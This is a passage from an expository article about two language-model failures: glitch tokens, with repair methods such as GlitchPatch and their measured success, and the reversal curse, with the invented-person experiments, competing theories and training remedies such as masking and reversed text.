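Suppose a model passes 6 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and a three-token replacement fixes 5 of the failures but breaks 1 of the successes. The replacement's score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is above the minimum of 0.05. A second broken prompt would have put it below the minimum. Candidates must also pass three other checks, and the best one must pass four more before GlitchPatch adopts it.

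Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10 per cent of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50 to 91.04 per cent. Tang and colleagues report that no normal token got worse. This follows from the design, because an input without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged. About 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no possible replacement because they were single bytes or other short units.

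Earlier repairs operate inside the model. The figures for three of them come from Tang and colleagues, who developed a competing method and tested all three repairs on the same ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations in the later layers | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding, mixed with those of normal neighbours | 58.39% |
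| GlitchCleaner | adds a small trained component that the token switches on | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | the sequence of input tokens | 85.10% |

GlitchEdit is the second least successful method, but it tests the explanation most directly. It changes one token's embedding and no other weights, and this fixes more than half of the failures. That is close to intervening on the proposed cause, and it shows that a bad embedding is responsible for many failures. It can't show how the embedding became bad. The evidence for that step is still OLMo's token counts and the comparison of models that share a vocabulary.

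### A wider definition

These methods mostly repair different tokens from the ones Land and Bartolo confirmed. Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat each token, spell it character by character and count its characters, and they class a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. Li and colleagues had already used the same three tasks in April 2024. This definition greatly affects how many tokens are classed as glitch tokens.

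| Model and test | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, below 1% on every repetitive prompt | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cannot repeat | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cannot repeat or spell | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cannot repeat, spell or count | 22,026 | 17.17% |

The two extra tasks account for only part of the increase. Repetition alone gives 21 times as many failures as Land and Bartolo confirmed in a closely related model with a vocabulary of the same size. One reason is that Tang and colleagues' test is stricter. A model that gives the right token a probability of 40 per cent and a near miss 45 per cent will write the near miss, which fails their test but easily passes the older one. Tang and colleagues also include tokens holding incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo set aside. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2 per cent,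 but this probably matters much less, because testing OLMo's entire vocabulary raised its count only from 175 to 191.

Lack of training is a good explanation for the 556 tokens, but probably not for all of the 22,026. Li and colleagues found that, under the wider definition, glitch tokens made up more than 2 per cent of the text in three widely used collections of instructions and chat conversations. Barely trained tokens should be almost absent from such text. Their examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 spelled as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and an offensive word that GPT-4 declined to repeat, surely because it had been trained to refuse.

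Differences between models also suggest that rarity in the training text doesn't fully explain glitch tokens. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data, yet only about a third of their glitch tokens coincide. The overlap should be much greater if rarity alone determined which tokens glitch. Model size also seems to matter. Llama-3.1-70B has 15,878 glitch tokens under the wider definition, while the 8B model, which has the same vocabulary, has 22,026.

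A model can use a word correctly without having learned its letters. It receives "hierarchy" as a single token, without the letters, and can learn the spelling only from text that reveals it, such as a dictionary or a misprint. Even a million ordinary sentences containing the token would teach it hardly anything about the spelling, though they would teach the meaning very well. Tang and colleagues reply that models count the characters of most tokens correctly, so a failure must depend on the particular token. That is true, but the cause could be an irregular spelling or an unusual length rather than a shortage of training.

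GlitchPatch's success doesn't settle whether the problem is an untrained entry or hidden spelling. Splitting a rare token gives the model familiar pieces, but splitting even a common word exposes more of its letters, so the repair should help with either problem. Splitting alone is also unreliable. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, they fixed only about half in each of the three models they tried. If untrained entries were the only problem, this should have fixed more of them.

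One result supports a broader common cause. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token in a natural passage, and GlitchPatch reduced the prediction loss by 3.8 per cent on average. Spelling should matter little for predicting those tokens, so at least some of the glitch tokens' embeddings carry too little information about meaning. But the figure is an average over a mixed group, and a minority of badly trained tokens could produce it. A better test would compare training counts like OLMo's with each kind of failure separately. If lack of training explains them all, spelling and counting errors should become rare among common tokens, as failures on the repetitive prompts do.

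### Reports from the commercial models of 2026

Tang and colleagues also write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, but their source for Opus 5 describes something else. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reports that the model gives very strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line, often writing what looks like another user's message. Hruss suggests that the model treats the prompt as unfinished text and continues it. *What Claude Saw Below* describes the trick in the same way, as a prompt that indicates more text will follow and then ends. The trigger is a phrase made of ordinary words, and similar phrases, such as "see the story below", also work.

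Tests of a related effect support that reading. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), a post on the blog Austin’s Nerdy Things, reports more than 1,300 trials that the blogger had Claude itself run. When the whole message was "---" or "##", Opus 5 often wrote a full story or report. These strings mark a dividing line and a heading in Markdown, a common notation for formatting text, so they are unlikely to be rare in training data. The HTML tag for the same dividing line had no such effect. With no other instructions, the model produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials. With one added line saying that it was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24. If an untrained embedding had caused the effect, that line probably would not have stopped it.

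For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens, which does not by itself indicate a bad vocabulary entry. For GPT-5, they cite a 2025 post about what gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, reveals about the company's training data. Their own results are better evidence that the problem persists in recent models. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, although how many of those count as under-trained again depends on the cutoff.

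## Isolating the reversal curse with invented facts

Researchers studying glitch tokens mostly had to work with training text that other people had chosen. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote their own training text to study a different quirk: a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that require "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked who her son was.

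The Cruise example proves little by itself. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so nobody outside the company can count how many sentences mention Cruise before his mother and how many mention her first. If the second kind was missing, GPT-4 failed to reverse a fact, but if both kinds were common, the failure must have another cause. A correct answer would be just as hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model's internet training data may already contain the question or an equivalent one.

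### Invented people in two orders

Berglund and colleagues therefore used facts that no model could have seen. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They divided these invented people at random into three groups of 30. In the training text, the name always came before the description for one group and after it for another. For the third group, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents.

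Each document was one short sentence. Each fact in the two one-order groups appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, which made 900 documents per group. Each fact in the third group appeared in 30 paraphrases for each order, which made 1,800 documents and brought the total to 3,600. The third group served only as a hint that facts stated in one order tend to appear in the other. If a model can learn this pattern, seeing 30 people described both ways should help.

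After fine-tuning GPT-3 on this text, Berglund and colleagues asked about each person in the one-order groups, using ten wordings that they had kept out of training. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion weights:

| What the prompt asks for | Trained with name first | Trained with description first |
|---|---|---|
| Description, given the name | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Name, given the description | 0.0% | 96.7% |

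Each row compares answers to the same kind of question. When asked for a person's name, GPT-3 almost always gave it if the description had come first in training, and never did if the name had come first. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the difference can't be due to names being easier than descriptions or some people being more memorable. The 50.0 per cent is lower than the 96.7 per cent partly because only exact matches counted, and a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

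This is the kind of intervention the third test requires, at least if the proposed cause is the order of the training text. It does not explain why order matters so much.

Another training setup might have worked, so Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and further settings on Meta's Llama-7B. Accuracy in the reverse direction stayed near zero. They also enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact. The smallest GPT-3 then scored 99.9 per cent on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0 per cent in reverse.

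### Comparing the right name with a random one

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something. Suppose fine-tuning had raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington", given her description, from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model would have learned a good deal about her, but some other name would still be more probable, so every answer would be wrong.

Fine-tuning makes all the invented names more probable, so a rise in the correct name's probability alone would be weak evidence that the model had linked the name to its description. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the correct name's probability with that of a random name from the same training text. The correct name should be more probable than the others only if the model has learned the link.

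They found no such link. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, which both correspond to about 3 in 100,000. None of the twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference. Each run compared only 30 pairs of names, so a faint association could have escaped notice. But the correct name had the lower average in eleven of the twelve runs, which is hardly what a faint association would produce. (The eleven are not strong evidence of an opposite effect either, because all the runs used the same people.)

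The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, followed by a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. Three of the four model sizes scored 100 per cent in both directions, and the smallest scored 100 per cent in one and 96.67 per cent in the other. The test was easy because the models could copy the answer from the prompt, but it shows that they understood the questions and that the curse is limited to facts learned in training.

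Another experiment used instructions instead of descriptions. Berglund and colleagues paired questions with answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with "Charlotte's Web". They wrote each pair as an instruction, with the question first in one dataset ("Answer … with …") and the answer first in the other ("Answer with … when you see …"). Each dataset contained 1,100 pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included an example of the question followed by its answer, and the models were tested on the other 100. Llama-1 models of three sizes got over 80 per cent right when the instructions put the question first, but under 7 per cent when they put the answer first, despite the 1,000 examples.

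### The celebrity test

To find out whether the curse affects real knowledge, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It identified 79 per cent of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name the child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time.

The two percentages have different bases. The first covers all the parents, while the second covers only those GPT-4 had already named, so its score for that group in the first direction is 100 per cent by construction. Selecting pairs this way also biases the comparison towards the first direction, because it leaves out any parent whom GPT-4 could have linked to a child only in the other direction. However, the scoring was lenient, since one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The average over single tries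 was 28 per cent.

GPT-4 may also have learned in fine-tuning not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. But the training text is still unknown, so the researchers call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative, and the case for the curse depends on the experiments with invented people.

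### Evidence from pretraining

Fine-tuning on 3,600 short sentences is not much like pretraining, so the curse might come from the fine-tuning. Two other groups found the same asymmetry at about the same time using methods that avoid this problem.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much adding a passage to the training text would change a completion's probability. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before Washington's name. The researchers then wrote passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a passage made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and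 Pfaff's name came last. Putting his name first greatly reduced the passage's influence, and deleting the office from that version had no further effect. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, much as fine-tuning made all of Berglund's invented names more probable.

The effect extends to translation. For a prompt that asks for an English text in Mandarin, Grosse and colleagues report that passages with the Mandarin first had at most a tenth of the influence of the same passages with the English first. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scores 0.020, so reversing the order removes nearly all the influence that the English added. They caution that influence functions only approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights, and could miss forms of learning that develop over a whole training run.

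Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so their experiment covers the whole training run. Each biography gave the person's name before their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then trained the models to name half of the people from these details and tested them on the other half. The models therefore had ample practice at the task, but had not practised naming the people in the test.

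Accuracy at identifying a person from their details was near zero, even when the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name. It stayed near zero when the training text included five differently worded biographies of each person with the sentences shuffled, although this variety raised accuracy on ordinary questions about a named person above 96 per cent. Larger models and training data covering millions of people gave the same result. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put some of the details before the name in the training text.

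They also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it could produce the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. The gap is striking, but the test is weaker because a sentence does not determine the one before it in the way that a full set of personal details determines a name.

### Objections to the description

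"A is B" does not always imply "B is A". Water is a liquid, but a liquid need not be water, so a model that reversed every such sentence would often be wrong. Lv and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found the original definition ambiguous and restated it using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. If R is "is the mother of", for example, R⁻¹ is "is a child of". Under their definition, a model has the curse if it handles "a R b" but has trouble with "b R⁻¹ a". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that the "A is B" shorthand can mislead, since swapping A and B may produce a claim that the original fact does not support.

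This objection improves the definition but weakens the evidence only slightly. Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person, and neither the instructions nor the translations depend on "is". The comparison with random names also does not require strict logical equivalence, because a model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film should give her name at least a little more probability than a random name when asked who directed it.

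*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order in which the two things in a fact appear in the training data, and rules out a failure to understand how a relation and its inverse are connected. It tested the two explanations separately, in controlled experiments on facts that link two things by a named relation. When the training data included both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

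People also recall things better in the order they learned them, which is why the alphabet is harder to say backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies of this effect and agree that their findings resemble it, but they know of no case in which people fail as completely as the models did. The comparison is also loose, because much of the human research concerns sequences such as lists of digits, and a person who can't say a list backwards may still have no trouble reversing a single fact about a film director. Even if people had the same limitation, the reversal curse would still be a real failure in models.

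### Models of 2025 and 2026

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts are repeated constantly while most are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

In the broadest recent test, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the source text, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. Twelve of the models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 had to answer at once, it recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts from direct questions and 74 per cent from reverse ones. When it could first write out intermediate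 reasoning ("thinking"), the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

These gaps are far smaller than the one for invented people, but they don't show that newer models have overcome the curse. Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere on the internet, often in the other order, and Calderon and colleagues could not control what the models were trained on. GPT-5 may answer most reverse questions because its training text included the facts in that order too.

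Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But a model can answer the multiple-choice version without any link from the club to the band. If "Oasis" is among the options, it can go from the band to the club, the direction it learned, and check that club against the question.

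Thinking may help in the same way, by letting a model propose candidates and check each one forwards. Calderon and colleagues favour the view that thinking helps models retrieve stored facts. They report that it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of stored but unrecalled facts, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts that were not stored. Checking candidates would produce a similar difference, because it also works only if the model has stored the fact in the forward direction. Allen-Zhu and Li had already seen GPT-4 use a similar workaround to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with the new number.

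Search should hide the gap even more, although Calderon and colleagues did not measure this because they excluded external tools. A search engine can find a page about Daphne Barrington from the title of her film, whether the page gives her name or the title first. Once that page is in the prompt, the model only has to reverse a fact stated there, which the smallest GPT-3 model could already do.

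Repeating the experiment with invented people on a current model, with thinking switched off and then on, would give a clearer answer. Even a high score in both directions would not show that the model had stored a single two-way fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that improve reverse recall and found signs that the resulting models still stored the two directions as separate entries.

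## Explaining the reversal curse and testing the theories against remedies

The experiments with invented people showed that the order of the training text causes the reversal curse, but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what is missing and therefore on which remedies should work.

### What a training step changes

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, trace the curse to individual weights. They study a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A". A and B are entities, and the arrows are a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". In this model the prediction of the last token depends on a single table of weights. Let w(A, B) be the weight from A to B, which is the amount that A at the start of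 the sentence adds to the score of B at the end. Then

probability of B after A = exp(w(A, B)) / sum of exp(w(A, v)) over all tokens v

A training step on "A → B" changes only the row of the table that belongs to A:

change in w(A, v) = η (y − p)

As in the rule for output embeddings, p is the model's probability for v, y is 1 if v came next and 0 if not, and η is the learning rate.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of four tokens (A, B and the two arrows) and all weights start at zero. Each token then has a probability of 25 per cent. With a learning rate of 1, one step on "A → B" adds 0.75 (1 − 0.25) to the weight from A to B and subtracts 0.25 from the weight from A to each of the other three tokens.

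| | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A to B | 0 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Probability of B after A | 25% | 48% | 65% |
| Weight from B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of A after B | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every weight leading out of B stays at zero, no matter how often the step is repeated, because B appears in this sentence only as the answer. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry.

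Their theorem covers a training set in which some pairs appear in both orders and others in only one. It assumes that the weights start at zero, that the vocabulary has far more than 100 tokens, and that the learning rate is below 1 but not extremely small. After enough steps, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training set. For the missing orders it is at most 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess. (The example above has too few tokens and too high a learning rate for the theorem, so it illustrates only the update.)

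The proof uses a severely simplified model in which the arrow in the middle of the sentence has no effect on the prediction, so the model would answer "A ←" exactly as it answers "A →". Such a model can't learn that one relation is the inverse of another, no matter how many pairs it sees in both orders. The theorem therefore shows that learning A to B doesn't teach the model B to A, but it doesn't rule out that a larger model could learn a general rule for reversing facts.

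In the theorem's table each weight can change independently, but tokens in a real model have overlapping embeddings. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analyse a simpler model whose tokens have random embeddings. There, training on one order can affect the other a little, and they prove a limit on how much:

reverse loss / its starting value ≥ (training loss / its starting value)^ε

The loss measures error and is high when the right answer has a low probability. The exponent ε can be very small if the embeddings are long enough. For instance, if ε is 0.01 and training cuts the loss on the trained facts to a thousandth of its initial value, the loss on the reversed fact is still at least 93 per cent of its initial value.

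To test whether depth matters, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed versions of the 60 pairs. They also measured how strongly each entity raised the score of its partner. The effect was large in every direction the model had trained on and close to zero in the others. This matches the pattern the theorem describes, in a much deeper network, though they measured the effect without intervening to test it.

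### Learning one order of prediction

The left-to-right training objective offers another way to describe the problem. In probability theory, the chance of a name and a film occurring together can be worked out from either end:

p(name) × p(film | name) = p(film) × p(name | film)

A left-to-right model that reads names before films learns the two quantities on the left of the equation. In principle they are enough to answer the reverse question, since one could run the model forwards from every name it knows and see which makes the film most probable. But the network doesn't do this search when it predicts a token, and nothing in its training forces its predictions to satisfy the equation.

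*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reversal curse to the order in which models learn to predict tokens. Factorisation splits the probability of a text into a chain of predictions, one for each token, and a text of ten tokens allows more than 3.6 million different orders. A model has the factorisation curse if the probability it gives a text changes with the order of prediction. Next-token training uses only one order, so a model can predict perfectly in that order and poorly in the others.

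For single tokens, this account and weight asymmetry both imply that a model must be trained to predict A from B. Their predictions differ for longer names. To answer a question with "Daphne Barrington", a model has to produce "Daphne" from the film alone and then "Barrington" from the film and "Daphne". Kitouni and colleagues therefore predict that some training methods will fail even though they show the model the film before the name, because they do not train those steps.

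### The same person as subject and object

Neither account explains why a model doesn't learn the general rule for inverting a fact. Many facts appear on the web in both orders, and a model that had learned the rule from them would not need to see each new fact both ways. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether transformers can learn such a rule and found that in one setting they can.

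In that setting, every entity and relation had its own embedding instead of a name made of tokens. Wang and Sun used six pairs of inverse relations. They trained models on both orders of the facts about one group of entities but only one order of the facts about another, then tested the missing orders. They scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity, so a perfect score is 1. The average score was between 0.81 and 0.98 for models with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and trained standard models on the names, accuracy on the missing orders was 0.0 per cent.

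The success conflicts with treating weight asymmetry as a law for all transformers trained left to right. It also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer experiment, in which each entity was also a single token. Wang and Sun used far more entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best result reached during training. They also scored predictions against the entities' own embeddings, so an entity apparently had the same embedding as subject and as object. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict.

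Wang and Sun favour an explanation based on the binding problem, the question in the study of the mind of how a brain or network joins scattered pieces of information into one concept. When a transformer reads a person's name, its lower layers assemble a representation of that person, and when it is about to write the name, a representation forms in its upper layers. Wang and Sun suggest that training does not connect the two representations, so the model represents an entity differently as subject and as object, and a fact learned about it in one role is not available in the other.

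They also suspect that similar names interfere with each other during learning. Suppose the names of two people, a and b, switch on the units α and β in the layer that assembles their representations, and let dₐ and d_b be the changes that training calls for in each representation. With the other layers held fixed, the actual change in a is

change in a = η (|α|² dₐ + (α · β) d_b)

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then |α|² is 2 and α · β is 1, so the representation of a moves half as far in the direction meant for b as in its own direction. Wang and Sun call this entanglement and expect it to accumulate from layer to layer.

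The accounts differ most clearly in what they expect a remedy to do.

| Account | What the model lacks | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Weight asymmetry | training on the weight from B to A | any training that predicts A from B |
| Factorisation | practice at other orders of prediction | training on many orders, including whole names |
| Binding | a link between an entity as subject and as object | a shared representation, even without the reversed fact |

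Wang and Sun tested the last of these by changing the model's design. Their version predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the next token, and training compares that prediction with the representation the lower layers form from the entity's name. An entity's representations as subject and as object therefore have to share a form. The model could reverse many facts it had seen in only one order. As Wang and Sun expected, it did worse when it had more layers and when more people shared each first or last name. In the deeper versions, performance fell to near zero once 20 people shared each name.

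A memory layer, which gives each name nearly separate storage, greatly improved the results. A model of almost the same size with wider ordinary layers improved only slightly, so the gain didn't come from extra capacity. Adding memory layers to a standard model didn't help, which suggests that the missing link between subject and object is the larger obstacle. But Wang and Sun had to specify where each name ended, and their memory layer relied on each name belonging to exactly one entity. They have shown that a shared representation can produce reversal in a small, artificial world. Nobody has made the corresponding change in a large language model, so it is still an open question whether the lack of a shared representation causes the curse there.

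In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also improve reversal without training on reversed facts, by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. So training on the missing order is not strictly necessary, though most remedies include it.

### Reversed training text

The most direct remedy is to train on every text twice, once as written and once reversed, which doubles the amount of training. Golovneva and colleagues tried several ways of reversing. Reversing the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" word by word gives "Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne". If a program first finds the names and titles and keeps them whole, the result is "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". Golovneva and colleagues also cut texts into random chunks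 and reversed the order of the chunks, which removes the need to find names.

Reversal training was far more accurate when names were kept whole. In a test with artificial names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8 per cent accuracy for names of two words, 16.9 per cent for three and 2.0 per cent for five. Keeping names whole gave 100 per cent at every length. Weight asymmetry alone doesn't explain this, because both methods place the later entity before the earlier one. The factorisation account does, because word-by-word reversal trains the model to produce a name backwards. These figures came out a few months before Kitouni and colleagues' paper, so they support the account but weren't predicted from it.

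Kitouni and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of two-token keys and values. Models learned all the pairs and some of the questions, and then had to answer the remaining questions in both directions.

| Training method | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus token-by-token reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
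| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% |

Token-by-token reversal didn't help at all, as the account predicts. But this result is hard to reconcile with the 95.8 per cent that Golovneva and colleagues got for two-word names, because both experiments put the parts of the name in the wrong order. Some other difference between the set-ups must matter.

Reversing text while keeping names whole can produce false sentences, such as "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington", and a model trained on many of them may learn to swap subject and object where it shouldn't. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities, in which A points to B and B points to C. The model should answer C when asked what B points to, and A when asked what points to B. After training on reversed text with names kept whole, models answered only about half the questions correctly in either direction,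 and in 44 per cent of cases they wrongly swapped subject and object. Marking the reversed text with special tokens, so that the model could tell which sentences were reversed, raised accuracy to 100 per cent in both directions.

### Filling in blanks

Masking hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the model to restore them from the rest. If it hides "Daphne Barrington" and leaves the film visible, the model practises predicting the name from the film, even though the name comes first in the text.

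Lv and colleagues compared masking with next-token prediction in GLM, a model that supports both. They fine-tuned it on the invented people whose names came before their descriptions, then asked it for descriptions (the trained order) and for names (the reversed order). They also developed BICO, a way of fine-tuning Llama models with masking. During training, BICO hides 15 per cent of the tokens and lets each position attend to later ones. At test time the model still writes from left to right.

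| Model | Fine-tuning | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next token | 69.33% | 0.00% |
| GLM-2B | filling blanks | 72.00% | 88.00% |
| GLM-10B | next token | 72.00% | 0.00% |
| GLM-10B | filling blanks | 63.33% | 74.00% |
| Llama-7B | next token | 67.33% | 0.00% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| Llama-13B | next token | 58.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.00% | 71.67% |

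The GLM rows are a good example of the comparison the third test requires, since the model and the facts are the same and only the training objective differs. The Llama rows show that using the causal mask when the model answers questions doesn't cause the reversal curse, because both versions use it then.

Neither kind of masking worked when the description came first in training and the model had to produce it from the name. BICO made the correct description more probable, but the models hardly ever wrote it out. Lv and colleagues suspect that pretraining has taught models to expect many possible descriptions of one person. The factorisation account suggests another reason, which is that masking rarely hides a whole description at once. If masking hides each token independently with a probability of 15 per cent, it hides both tokens of a two-token name about once in 44 sentences, but all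 ten tokens of a ten-token description only about once in 170 million. The model then gets almost no practice at producing the description from the name alone.

This is why Kitouni and colleagues recommend masking each text at a random rate, anywhere from none of its tokens to all of them. This method solved the key-value task and raised accuracy from 0 to 68 per cent on a task of naming 10,000 invented people given their birth dates, though learning this reverse direction took much longer than learning the forward one. They mostly used a different architecture for each objective, but report consistent results when they used the same one throughout.

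On facts from Wikipedia articles the gain was much smaller. A model with 100 million weights answered 7.9 per cent of backward questions correctly after random-rate masking, compared with 4.3 per cent after left-to-right training. Its score on forward questions was lower with masking, at 11 per cent against 14. BICO hardly improved backward reasoning in mathematics. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on ordinary word problems, then gave it the answer and asked for one of the starting numbers. BICO raised accuracy from 5.33 to 6.53 per cent, so recalling a name from a description evidently has little to do with working a calculation backwards.

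### Stored evidence and attention

Random-rate masking is closely related to the training method for masked diffusion models. These language models start with a text made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. They show the reversal curse much less than left-to-right models do, and researchers have usually attributed this to the masking objective.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, consider that explanation incomplete. If the training text says "Alice's child is Bob", masking can turn it into "[blank]'s child is Bob", which trains the model to recover "Alice" when "Bob" is to the right of the blank. In the reverse question, "Bob's parent is [blank]", "Bob" is to the left. The model was never trained on that arrangement, and the masking objective does not by itself explain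 why training on the first arrangement should help with the second.

Their answer is to split the prediction in two. In a one-layer model, what Bob contributes to the score of Alice is

attention from the blank to Bob × stored evidence from Bob to Alice

The stored evidence is a weight like those in Zhu and colleagues' table. With a relative position encoding, such as one that rotates queries and keys, position affects only the attention, so the evidence is the same wherever Bob appears. Suppose training raises the evidence from 0 to 5, and the blank's attention weight on Bob is 0.8 in the trained arrangement and 0.4 in the reversed one. Alice's score then rises by 4 in the trained arrangement and by 2 in the reversed one, even though the model has never seen the reversed one.

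A left-to-right model gets no such benefit because it predicts Alice before Bob appears in its input. "Alice's child is Bob" therefore trains the weight from Alice to Bob but never the one from Bob to Alice. The masking objective is needed to create evidence for that reverse link, and the shared storage makes the evidence usable in a different position.

The argument also requires the blank to attend to Bob in both arrangements. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under rotary encoding and given certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. They acknowledge that nobody has established these assumptions for practical models. Under ALiBi, an encoding that only adds a penalty for distance, the correlation is perfect. With learned absolute positions, which add a vector to the embedding at each position, the evidence itself varies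 with position, so transfer should be worst.

This gives a prediction that an experiment can test by changing only the encoding. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences containing a lower-case letter, its upper-case partner somewhere to the right, and filler. The models then had to recover the lower-case letter when it was on the right.

| Position encoding | Trained order, length 10 | Reversed, length 10 | Trained order, length 20 | Reversed, length 20 |
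|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Rotary | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The results fall in the predicted order at both lengths, and scores in the trained direction stay near 100 per cent throughout. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0.00 per cent on reversed sequences. An account based on the masking objective alone would not predict these differences, because all three masked models had the same objective.

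The evidence is less direct for large models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child facts in one order. The probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily but stayed below that for the trained order. Attention scores for the two orders were correlated, and changes that reduced the error for one tended to reduce it for the other. These results fit the theory, but they didn't alter LLaDA's storage or attention to test whether its ability to answer reverse questions would change.

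Their small task also leaves out the relation. Each lower-case letter is paired with its upper-case partner, so a model could do well with the equivalent of answering "Alice" whenever it sees "Bob". Real questions require the model to take the relation into account, since "Bob's child is [blank]" should not produce Alice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how a model learns what an inverse relation means.

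### Two directions, two entries

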